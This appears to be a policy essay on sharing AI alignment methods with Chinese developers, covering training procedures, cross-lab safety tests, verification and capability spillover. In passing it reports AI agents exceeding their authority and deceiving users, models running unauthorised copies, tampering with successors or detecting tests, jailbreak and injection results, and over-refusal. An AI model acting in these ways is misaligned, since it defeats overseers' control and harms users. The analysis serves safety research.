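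An interpretability team at Google DeepMind eventually had more success adapting Anthropic's published techniques, including those of Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues, to Gemini 3 Flash. Fine-tuning on conversations improved the model's behaviour on all four safety tests, though only slightly on some. Training on documents beforehand helped on most of them, and the model lost little or none of its general ability.

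The team spent many weeks of full-time work without getting positive results from the documents. At first it started from a model already trained to chat, and the new training damaged the model's skills. This also made the safety tests harder to interpret, because a model that can no longer use its tools can look like one that is refusing to misuse them. Starting from a pretrained model instead seemed to help.

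Other mistakes were harder to spot. The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague, and wrote examples of this. Each example was sensible on its own, but together they trained the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the user wanted to know what 1 + 1 was. The team eventually wrote a program to search its training data for patterns that appeared too often.

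Google DeepMind's experience gives a rough idea of what a written account leaves out. Its engineers were among the best equipped in the world and had detailed descriptions of the techniques, but they still lost weeks, and they did not run the experiments that would show which of their fixes mattered. That delay is small compared with the seven years that American and Russian weapon scientists needed to reach their main subject. A leading Chinese laboratory could probably do about as well as Google DeepMind, and it could now read about Google DeepMind's mistakes first. A smaller developer without spare researchers or computing power might give up.

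### What a published constitution leaves out

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new "constitution" for Claude, which describes the values and priorities it wants the model to have. Anyone may use the text for any purpose without permission, so a Chinese developer could adopt it. Anthropic explained in general terms that Claude uses the constitution to write training data, such as conversations and rankings of possible answers. It said it aimed to release more materials useful for training, and warned of a gap between the constitution's ideals and the model's behaviour.

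*Teaching Claude Why*, published in May, disclosed much more of the method. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, puts the constitution's length at a little over 35,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words. The smallest dataset that worked well for Kutasov and colleagues had 3 million tokens, more than 80 times as many. In it, users ask for advice about ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives thoughtful answers that fit the constitution.

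To make this dataset, Claude invented dilemmas based on sections of the constitution, revised them and drafted answers. It then reread each conversation alongside the relevant section and rewrote the answer to fit the section better. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of the tests before training on the dataset and in about 1 percent afterward. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the final rewriting, the figure was 19 percent. Another developer could therefore have the whole constitution and follow most of the procedure but get little of the benefit.

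A model can also learn the contents of such a document without acting on them. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits the team wanted but did not reliably show them in conversation. The procedure also needs a reasonably well-behaved model to write the examples. Kutasov and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 partly because the larger Claude Opus 4 was more prone to misalignment. A rival whose own models were all badly aligned would find it harder to start using the procedure.

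Kutasov and colleagues warn that even the fuller account may leave out details that matter elsewhere, and that other companies' base models may respond differently. Publishing the principles is easy and politically attractive for a government, but sharing the training data and the engineers' experience would probably do more to make the rival's AI systems safer.

### Testing another developer's models

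Tests seem to transfer more easily than training methods. In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) found the exercise straightforward overall, although both companies had to relax some outside safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI tested Claude through the same kind of public connection customers use, so neither company had to hand over a model.

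In OpenAI's tests, the Claude models followed a developer's instructions very well when a user tried to override them, but were weaker than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini against some *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 percent of the questions in tests of factual accuracy, while o3 and o4-mini answered more but made more things up. In Anthropic's tests, o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

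An approach that generally makes one company's models safer can make another company's model less safe, at least on some tests. OpenAI considered it a general strength for a model to reason before answering, and its reasoning models did well in most of the tests. But Claude Opus 4 did worse on tests of scheming with reasoning on than with it off.

The tests also needed adjusting. OpenAI used an automatic grader to score answers to 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises. The grader often marked polite redirections as failures, especially from Claude, which tended to redirect where other models refused bluntly. After reading many of the answers, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of the apparent gap between the two companies' reasoning models to grading errors. Another test used prompts that people had found by attacking OpenAI's own models, so it could easily miss weaknesses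 that only Claude had. A Chinese laboratory that received these tests would need people to check the answers and look for new attacks.

### What comparisons between companies show

CAISI has tested several Chinese models in the same way, without their developers' involvement. In September 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, running DeepSeek's weights itself instead of using the company's service, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of malicious requests when jailbroken, against 8 percent for American models. Agents based on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow instructions planted by an attacker.

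Results ten months later were more mixed. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) describes tests in which instructions were planted in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the best of 31 public attacks. None succeeded, but GLM-5.2 resisted attacks tailored to it less well than American models did. It refused most of the openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused to build working exploits for software flaws when the task did not sound malicious. It answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI and its British counterpart found that a later Chinese model, Kimi K3, would also help develop exploits.

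The results do not establish that Chinese developers lack safety methods that American developers have. CAISI tested the American models with the filters that customers normally encounter, but ran the Chinese models on its own servers with only their built-in safeguards. The models also differ in size, age, purpose and training. A company may also know a method but leave it out to save money or please users.

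Even models from one company can differ in this way. In the 2025 exercise, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse. OpenAI's teams presumably have access to each other's methods, so lack of access probably does not explain the difference. Part of the explanation may be that o3 reasons before answering, but o4-mini does too.

Test results also depend on what the testers count and detect. When NIST, the agency that houses CAISI, studied agents that cheat on benchmarks, it cautioned that its figures showed what its detection tool had found and were not absolute claims about any model.

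To show that a method causes an improvement, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without it, as Li and colleagues did. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) includes a comparison that comes closer to this than most. DeepSeek made several small reasoning models by training existing models on the outputs of its large model, R1. In tests across five datasets, the new models were consistently easier to push into harmful answers than the models they were built on. DeepSeek had apparently passed on R1's reasoning skill but weakened the models' existing safety training.

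### What Chinese laboratories do already

The same study ranked 13 model families, and the safest three were Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, an OpenAI family and a Google family. Recent Qwen models were much safer than their predecessors. But recent models from Huawei, ByteDance and Z.ai did worse than a Llama model that Meta had released more than a year earlier. Safety practice seems to vary at least as much within China as between China and the United States, so the effect of sharing a method with China could depend heavily on who received it.

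Chinese researchers also test for the dangers that worry American researchers. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory evaluated 18 models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems (*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, 2025). For each area the laboratory set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable danger. No model crossed a red line. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for self-replication or for deception and scheming, but none crossed it for hacking or uncontrolled AI research.

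Those results are now old, and newer models are far better at hacking. The choice of what to test is more informative, because a laboratory that already tests for self-replication and scheming understands why they matter and has staff who could judge the quality of an American test.

More recent Chinese work has moved towards shared procedures. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, published in November, had two co-leaders, one Chinese and one based in Britain, and contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent. It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping ways for people to take over a system or shut it down. It also calls for countries to coordinate their safety evaluations so that results are comparable. The report does not commit any of the companies to following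 these recommendations, and it does not cover military AI.

Americans could also learn from Chinese developers' technical work. GLM-5.2 resists public attacks unusually well for an open-weight model, but outsiders don't know why, because Z.ai published no results of its own on safeguards or resistance to hijacking. The public jailbreaks that CAISI tried often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed, the opposite of what an attacker wants. If Z.ai did this deliberately, its method would interest any developer that releases open weights. American safety researchers have already found Chinese open-weight models useful as test subjects, as the work on Qwen shows.

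### Whether any method is good enough to share

A more basic objection is that no laboratory has an alignment technique it can trust on the most powerful systems. Kutasov and colleagues write that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved, and their checks cannot rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action in some untested situation. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and tried to deceive someone. Several of the developers involved presumably had the best methods then available.

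Advocates of sharing can reply that a partial method still prevents some accidents. How much it helps depends on how many opportunities there are for an accident. Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each time it has an opportunity to, and a shared method cuts this to 1 in 10,000. Over 1,000 opportunities, the chance of at least one disaster falls from 63 percent to about 10 percent. Over 10,000, it falls only from nearly 100 percent to 63 percent. A partial method therefore helps a lot while AI systems have limited power and people can correct the systems' mistakes, but much less once millions of copies are running and a single failure is irreversible.

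The reply also depends on the method reducing the danger rather than hiding it. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on dilemmas similar to those in their tests. The models then passed the tests much more often, but misbehaved no less on a separate set of checks. Without such checks, a developer that trained its model this way would wrongly believe the model was safe. A rival that received both a test and the training data for passing it could easily make this mistake, and might deploy the model more widely as a result. Anyone who shares an alignment technique should therefore also share tests that differ from the training data, and explain why the rival should not train on them.

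The objection is weaker when the recipient is behind. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable as an American model released six months earlier, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. An American developer could therefore offer methods it had already tried on models of similar strength and explain how they had failed. That advantage would disappear if the Chinese developer caught up, or if it used the extra reliability to build a system more powerful than any the method had been tested on.

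## Whether a rival uses what it is given, and how others could tell

A developer can have a safety method that works on its models and still not use it in every project. The method may add weeks to a training run, or make the model refuse tasks its owner wants done. A company that applies it to a product with millions of customers may see no need for it in an experimental model that only its own engineers use.

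Secret projects are probably the least likely to use a shared safety technique. If a military laboratory hides its work from civilian regulators, they cannot insist on safeguards, and its engineers may never meet the people who learned the method from abroad. American advice on nuclear security in China met the same difficulty with military sites. Armed forces may also dislike the method, since a model that needs approval before doing anything irreversible is awkward to use in a weapon.

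A developer in a close race may skip a slow method to keep its lead, or use it too late. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. For example, a misaligned model might start running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company, or tamper with its successor. In 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and Apollo says that tests of a finished model could not have caught that problem because it arose much earlier in development. A rival that applied a shared method only in the last weeks before release would leave the earlier period uncovered.

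A state benefits from using a good safety method, whereas keeping to an arms limit means giving up weapons it would like to have. A state will probably use a method that adds a day to a six-month project, whether or not anyone checks. Doubts about use matter most for methods that are slow or expensive, or that make the model less useful.

### Why use is harder to see than computing power

Computing power leaves physical evidence. Advanced chips come from a few factories, and a data centre that can train a leading model uses so much electricity that it is hard to hide. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has and how long they ran can estimate the most computing the site could have done. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for checking this are still at an early stage and would need to withstand physical tampering.

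A training method leaves much less evidence. Two data centres could train similar models on the same schedule, one with the method and one without, and look identical from a satellite. Electricity use would not reveal the difference either, because the training data for a method like Kutasov and colleagues' is tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining.

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) compares two possible nuclear bans. A ban on producing fissile material, the explosive ingredient of a bomb, is relatively easy to check because reactors and enrichment plants are large, few and slow. A ban on turning that material into weapons is harder to check because the work is small-scale and quick, could take place at many military bases, and looks like ordinary explosives testing. For AI, counting chips is like checking the ban on production, while confirming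 that a developer used a particular training method is like checking the ban on making weapons.

Inspecting only military sites would not be enough, because the same data centre could train an AI shopping assistant one month and a military planning system the next. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the dilemma states face when they want to limit some military technology without losing its civilian uses.

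### What a passed test is worth

In an illustration with invented numbers, a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival applies a shared method in every major training run. The state then tests the rival's newest model. Rivals that use the method pass this test 95 percent of the time, and rivals that do not use it pass 60 percent of the time.

Among 1,000 such rivals, 300 would use the method, and 285 of them would pass. Of the 700 non-users, 420 would pass. Users would then make up 285 of the 705 passes, so a pass would raise the state's belief that a rival uses the method from 30 percent to about 40 percent. If users passed at the same rate but only 10 percent of non-users did, users would make up 285 of 355 passes, and a pass would raise the belief to about 80 percent.

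Failing the first test lowers the belief to about 5 percent, and failing the second lowers it to about 2 percent. An honest rival has a 5 percent chance of failing by bad luck, so it takes a risk by agreeing to either test.

In Illustration A, preventive action stopped being worthwhile once *e*, the believed chance of escape, fell below about 0.143. Suppose *e* is 0.05 if the rival uses the method and 0.20 if it does not. If the state believes there is a 30 percent chance that the rival uses it, *e* averages 0.155, and the state still has a reason to attack. A pass on the weaker test lowers *e* to 0.139, barely below the threshold, and a pass on the stronger test lowers it to 0.08. So even a poor test can change a close decision, but one alarming intelligence report could reverse it.

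A rival that passed the weaker test once without using the method will probably pass again for the same reason. A second pass should therefore probably raise the belief that the rival uses the method by less than it would if the two results were independent, in which case the belief would rise to about 52 percent.

Some non-users pass because they have found another method that works just as well, and they are no more dangerous than users. Others pass because they trained the model on the test, or because the model detected that it was being tested. A state that wants to avoid accidents should care more about telling these two groups apart than about proving that its rival used one particular method.

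### What each check can establish

Released open-weight models are the easiest to check because testers don't need permission, as CAISI's tests of Chinese models showed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models with "no company involvement", while METR evaluated several American models in partnership with their developers.

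Such tests show how a released model behaves, not how its developer trained it or what other models the developer has. A company could release a safe model and keep a less safe one for its own use. The giver could get somewhat better evidence that the rival uses what it is given by including harmless oddities in the training data it shares, then looking for traces of them in the rival's models. But the rival might find and remove the oddities, and would then have reason to wonder what else was in the data.

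A *verifiable audit* lets outsiders confirm that an audit's reported results are accurate. For example, a Chinese laboratory might run an agreed test on an unreleased model and publish the score with a cryptographic proof that it came from that model. American officials could then trust the score without having the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that audits could also verify whether a developer trained a model on a given dataset, which would come much closer to proving that the developer used what it was given. Mathematical proof that a model will behave safely is further away, and Bucknall and colleagues judge existing formal verification methods inadequate for language models and complex autonomous agents.

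Attested training records could cover a whole training run. The developer would save intermediate versions of the model and commit to a digital fingerprint of each version and of the data used to get from one to the next. If the developer later altered a file, its fingerprint would no longer match. A checker would then repeat parts of the training and compare the results.

If 10 of 1,000 stretches were false and the checker repeated 100 at random, the chance of catching at least one would be about 65 percent. With only one false stretch, it would be 10 percent. Alignment training may occupy just a few stretches, so the checker should include those. Computers do not always produce exactly the same result twice, which makes an honest mismatch hard to tell from a false record. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) outlines ways to control this problem when people run finished models.

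The records cover only the runs that the developer admits to. "Compute accounting" can put an upper limit on how much computing they leave out. If a site has 100,000 chips and runs them for 100 days, it has used 10 million chip-days. If the records account for 9.5 million, any hidden run at that site used at most half a million.

Inspectors can confirm that the chips are where the developer says they are, question engineers and watch a test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that many ideal technical solutions were not yet feasible, but that more access, including physical inspections of data centres, could often substitute for them. Inspections don't solve the problem of undeclared sites, though someone who works at one might reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* considers how to protect such whistleblowers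 from their own government.

### When checking exposes too much

More access makes an inspection more convincing, but it also reveals information the inspecting state could use against its host. Coe and Vaynman argue that this trade-off is the main reason arms control is rare. In their model, one state promises not to arm and the other monitors it. The monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the deal.

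The first requirement can be written, leaving out the discount on future gains, as

[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

A state that cheats gives up *k* and succeeds in that period with probability *λ*. If it does not succeed, monitoring catches it with probability *τ*. *S* is the most the other state can offer for compliance, and *G* is how much better success is than punishment. The left side is the reward the cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

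Suppose *S* is 10, *G* is 30 and *k* is 1. Monitoring then has to catch cheating at least 38 percent of the time if *λ* is 0.2, and at least 71 percent if *λ* is 0.3, because a quicker cheat leaves less time to notice. But if *G* is 10 and *λ* is 0.2, the deal holds without monitoring. Skipping a safety method that takes little time or effort is like this last case, since the cheat gains little, but skipping one that takes months in a close race may be more like the first two.

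The second requirement is especially awkward here because the check is meant to make an attack less likely. In the version of Illustration A where *D* is 100 and sharing lowers the total expected loss to 52.5, sabotage with an even chance of working averts a loss of about 26. That is less than the 40 the state would lose by attempting it, so the state holds back. If inspectors learn enough about the rival's data centres to raise the chance of success to 90 percent, sabotage averts about 47 and becomes worthwhile. Bucknall and colleagues warn that inspectors might learn about a data centre's hardware, vulnerabilities and security systems.

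Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's historical cases. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. American intelligence agencies had little direct evidence of continuing programmes, but they knew Iraq was skilled at concealment, so they could have found just as little if the programmes had continued.

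Between the world wars, the most successful arms limits covered the construction of large warships, which states could verify through espionage. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own, though the superpowers accepted inspections in the rare cases where these revealed little beyond what was being verified.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when a state keeps other secrets in the same place as the thing to be inspected. This could make alignment training hard to check, because the records that would show whether a laboratory used a method may also reveal its architecture, its data and how far ahead it is. Still, agreements are possible in tense periods as well as calm ones, according to a War on the Rocks analysis of a wider range of arms control efforts.

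### Outsiders inside American companies

In late 2026 two American companies began admitting evaluators to their offices. Before that, outside testers worked under tighter limits. For example, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it access to the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic compared them with the examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls within them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)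 says the company chose this arrangement because some safety-relevant information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows that information to evaluators instead of the public.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them put six people inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement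 learning run so far, including intermediate versions of the model and records from the systems that monitored it. Such evidence could show whether a developer had used a safety method.

Other terms are more restrictive. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a handful of models and some internal alignment tests. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI refused. Critics told NPR that these arrangements fell far short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says that only two of the four organisations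 seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

METR's first reports from Anthropic are encouraging in one respect, because METR contradicted its host in public, which makes it more believable when it agrees. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

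But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Readers cannot check the redacted evidence, so they have to trust METR, and a foreign government has less reason to do so than most readers.

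### Whether resident evaluators could work between states

METR does not build competing models, so Anthropic can show it information and redact that information from the report later. A Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, or an American one at Alibaba, would still know the redacted information after going home. Their hosts would probably impose much tighter restrictions than those at OpenAI, which would make a favourable report less convincing.

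Each government could instead rely on evaluators inside its own companies and let the two groups compare methods and conclusions. This would expose far less, but its value depends on how often a domestic evaluator would approve a developer that had skipped the method. American officials would probably suspect that evaluators who answer to the Chinese government would do so often. Public criticism also helps to deter false approvals in the United States. Three OpenAI employees who worked on safety spoke out after the company fired them, and a Chinese engineer might risk much more by doing the same.

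A narrower arrangement might be possible. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators confirm or refute specific safety claims made by a developer. Between states, the claim might be that every training run above a certain size included an agreed method and passed an agreed test. Residents would report only that the claim was true, false or impossible to settle. To keep them from learning much more, the host could make them search its records through software that gives only those three answers. Under the Open Skies Treaty, as Bucknall and colleagues describe, members similarly let one another's aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution.

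Such an arrangement would suit commercial laboratories best. It might make a state more confident that Alibaba or Anthropic uses a method, but it would give little evidence about a military project in a building that no resident has visited.

### Backdoors in the checking tools

Both sides would have to trust the software, so they might want to build it together. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a state could then hide a "verification backdoor" in it and later fake compliance. The software might, for example, accept any training record that contained a certain pattern. Pakistan feared that a foreign lock would disable its own weapons, whereas this backdoor would deceive the state relying on the check.

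Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the code for such tools in public and offering large rewards to people who find flaws. This would make planting a backdoor riskier, but an intelligence service could pay more than the reward for a flaw it wanted to keep. The chips could still contain backdoors even if the code is open, so the two sides would also need ways to inspect hardware. Each side could build its own copy of the tool from the public code, run both copies on the same records and investigate any difference in the results.

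A developer that sees test questions in advance can train its model to pass. The two sides could therefore publish the procedure for choosing questions but keep the questions secret until the day of the test.

### Suspicion of the giver

The recipient also has to judge the giver's motives. A safety method might be meant to slow Chinese developers down, and the checks that come with it might be used to spy on them. Both suspicions have some basis. Amodei's call for a slowdown was also a call to keep the American lead, and Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or gather information for strikes.

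Friendly statements are weak evidence that an offer is honest, because a hostile giver would make them too. A *costly signal* is an action whose drawbacks an honest state would accept but a dishonest one would not. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that China thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an American offer is honest. If 95 percent of honest givers and 90 percent of dishonest ones would make a friendly speech, hearing one raises China's estimate only to 31 percent. If 60 percent of honest givers but only 10 percent of dishonest ones would take some costly step, seeing that step raises the estimate from 30 to 72 percent. If the United States refuses to take the step, the estimate falls from 30 to 16 percent.

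The most natural way for the giver to show that it isn't just trying to hold its rival back is to use the method itself and accept the same checks. If the method slows training by 5 percent, a state with only that aim gains little by slowing itself equally. The giver could also go first, for instance by opening the training records of one of its own released models before asking to see any of China's. It could explain how the method had failed on its own systems, which would be a credible sign of good faith because the disclosure would be embarrassing and might help attackers.

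Some steps are difficult for political rather than technical reasons. The letter that General Qian requested about past nuclear cooperation would have taken almost no effort to write, but it would have been a meaningful signal, partly because it was so unpopular in Washington.

Suspicion of spying is harder to allay, because the most convincing way to do so is to ask for no access. The giver would then rely on tests of released models and its own intelligence gathering, and might end up little more confident than the 40 percent in the illustration. It could first share, without conditions, a method that takes few resources to use, since the rival would probably use it anyway. It could then ask for access only when it later shares a method the rival might be tempted not to use.

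## How much capability leaks with a safety technique

A safety technique makes a good unconditional first offer only if it adds little to what the rival's AI can do. Capability spillover can raise the world frontier (the best system anyone can build) and can narrow the gap between the leader and the rival.

Suppose the leader is eight months ahead, roughly CAISI's estimate of the American lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a technique saves a developer one month of work. If the technique is new to both countries, the gap stays at eight months but dangerous capabilities arrive a month sooner. If the leader already uses it, sharing it cuts the gap to seven months without advancing the frontier.

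Raising the frontier of AI capabilities gives everyone less time to prepare, and Bucknall and colleagues note that this may be a reason not to do some research, even alone. If sharing a technique narrows the gap between the leader and its rivals, it mainly hurts the leader, who loses some of the margin that allows a pause for safety work and has more reason to fear domination.

By the rough estimate in Illustration A, spillover would restore the reason to attack only if it raised *k*, the chance that a rival in control seeks to dominate, by more than 11 percentage points, which is a lot for one technique. But if the technique lowered the chance of escape to 0.10 instead of 0.05, a rise of 6 points would be enough.

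### How safety work makes AI more capable

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard example, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documented its effects early on. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's base model GPT-3 on about 13,000 of these examples. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to other prompts, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 more likely to give answers that the second model predicted would rank highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

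Contractors hired to rate answers preferred those of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85 percent of the time. In tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but it was no less biased.

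The human feedback training that turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT probably added little knowledge. On some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 until the researchers mixed some of the original kind of training back in. The feedback seems mostly to have made existing abilities easier to use. That still counts as spillover, because a rival's army or industry benefits from what a model reliably does when asked.

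Testers add capability in a different way. To find out whether a model could help someone build a weapon, they need to see the best it can do, since a weak test would make a dangerous model look harmless. They look for prompts and tools that draw out its full ability, a practice called *elicitation*. Bucknall and colleagues cite the prompt "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks. The prompt is useful in testing, but developers have also put it in the standing instructions of some reasoning models.

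*Interpretability* research studies what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. In a hypothetical case, researchers looking for signs of deception might find that a model often works out the right answer halfway through its calculations and then loses it. The finding would help explain some false statements, and engineers would also know what to fix in training to make the model more accurate. Capability gains from interpretability research are especially hard to estimate.

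Tests for dangerous capabilities can also serve as targets. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) contains questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and hacking. Safety researchers use it to check whether they have suppressed such knowledge in a model, which a low score would indicate. A weapons programme could aim for a high score instead, and its engineers could use the same questions to check whether each change in training had brought progress.

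### Four risks in four areas

Bucknall and colleagues give the most systematic treatment of what might leak. They ask whether cooperation would advance the global frontier, help a rival gain ground, expose sensitive information about other strategic technology, or give a malicious partner an opening to do harm. They apply these questions to verification, protocols, evaluation and infrastructure, which means hardware and software that support safety research, such as a shared computing cluster. The table summarizes their assessments.

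| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps the rival gain ground | Exposes sensitive information | Gives an opening for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, with some exceptions | Avoidable in many cases | Possibly, about chips and data centres | Yes, through tampering with the tools |
| Protocols | Very little | Very little | Not necessarily | Little, though states may tilt standards |
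| Infrastructure | Possibly, but perhaps only slightly | Unlikely to go unnoticed | Possibly, about national systems | Yes, through misuse or tampering |
| Evaluation | Only indirectly | Possibly, through elicitation and targets | Depends on the subject | Little for shared datasets, more for joint testing |

These ratings explain why Bucknall and colleagues prefer verification and protocols, but they do not advise against cooperation on infrastructure and evaluation.

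Protocols carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is that a country shapes an international standard to suit its own industry. World Trade Organisation rules require members to prefer international standards to domestic ones. Chinese actors have used these rules to justify imposing telecommunications standards on foreign companies in China, having largely written those standards themselves. Bucknall and colleagues consider such misuse the exception.

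Most verification tools confirm a claim about an AI system without improving it. A method for proving how much computing power a training run used, for example, does not help anyone train a better model. Mathematical proofs about a model's behaviour are a possible exception, because they might reveal properties its developers did not know about. The more serious risks are that verification exposes sensitive information or that the tools contain backdoors. For instance, building a verification device into a chip could require detailed knowledge of the chip, though some proposed devices would work without it.

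The risk of leaking capability is more mixed for infrastructure and evaluation. A shared computing cluster could train a dangerous model as easily as a safe one, but the partners could watch what the others did on it. Sharing general testing software, such as Britain's Inspect or Singapore's Moonshot, would probably reveal nothing sensitive. Two countries could test for false or biased answers without discussing secrets, but a joint test of hacking ability would be much more delicate. Bucknall and colleagues also see less risk in evaluating the systems that monitor and control AI than in evaluating the models directly. Those systems are meant to catch a model that has begun to misbehave, so evaluating them is relevant to the fear that an AI will escape human control.

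The framework is a limited guide to what states should share. It does not consider benefits, its ratings rest on argument rather than experiment, and Bucknall and colleagues chose areas where cooperation had already begun or had prominent advocates. Most importantly, the four areas do not include alignment training, and the paper mentions RLHF mainly as an example of a safety technique that also improves performance. A state that fears a rival's AI will escape has a particular interest in that AI's goals, which alignment training shapes most directly.

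### Do safety scores rise with capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how closely safety scores follow general capability. They gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, which combined its results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and language. This score accounted for about 71 percent of the variation between models. They compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

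| What the safety test rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer in conversation | 0.79 |
| Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
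| Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| Lacking hazardous knowledge of biology | −0.88 |

On average, two ordinary capability tests had a correlation of 0.675 with each other. By that standard, the first four tests in the table are close to capability tests. Ren and colleagues judged that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined had this problem. More capable models scored higher on tests of ethical knowledge but also tended to flatter the user more.

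Small choices of method greatly changed how closely a safety measure tracked accuracy. Two common measures test whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score also improves when the model is right more often, and its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95. The other measures only the mismatch, and its correlation was 0.20. A laboratory could improve the Brier score, and report progress on safety, just by building a more accurate model.

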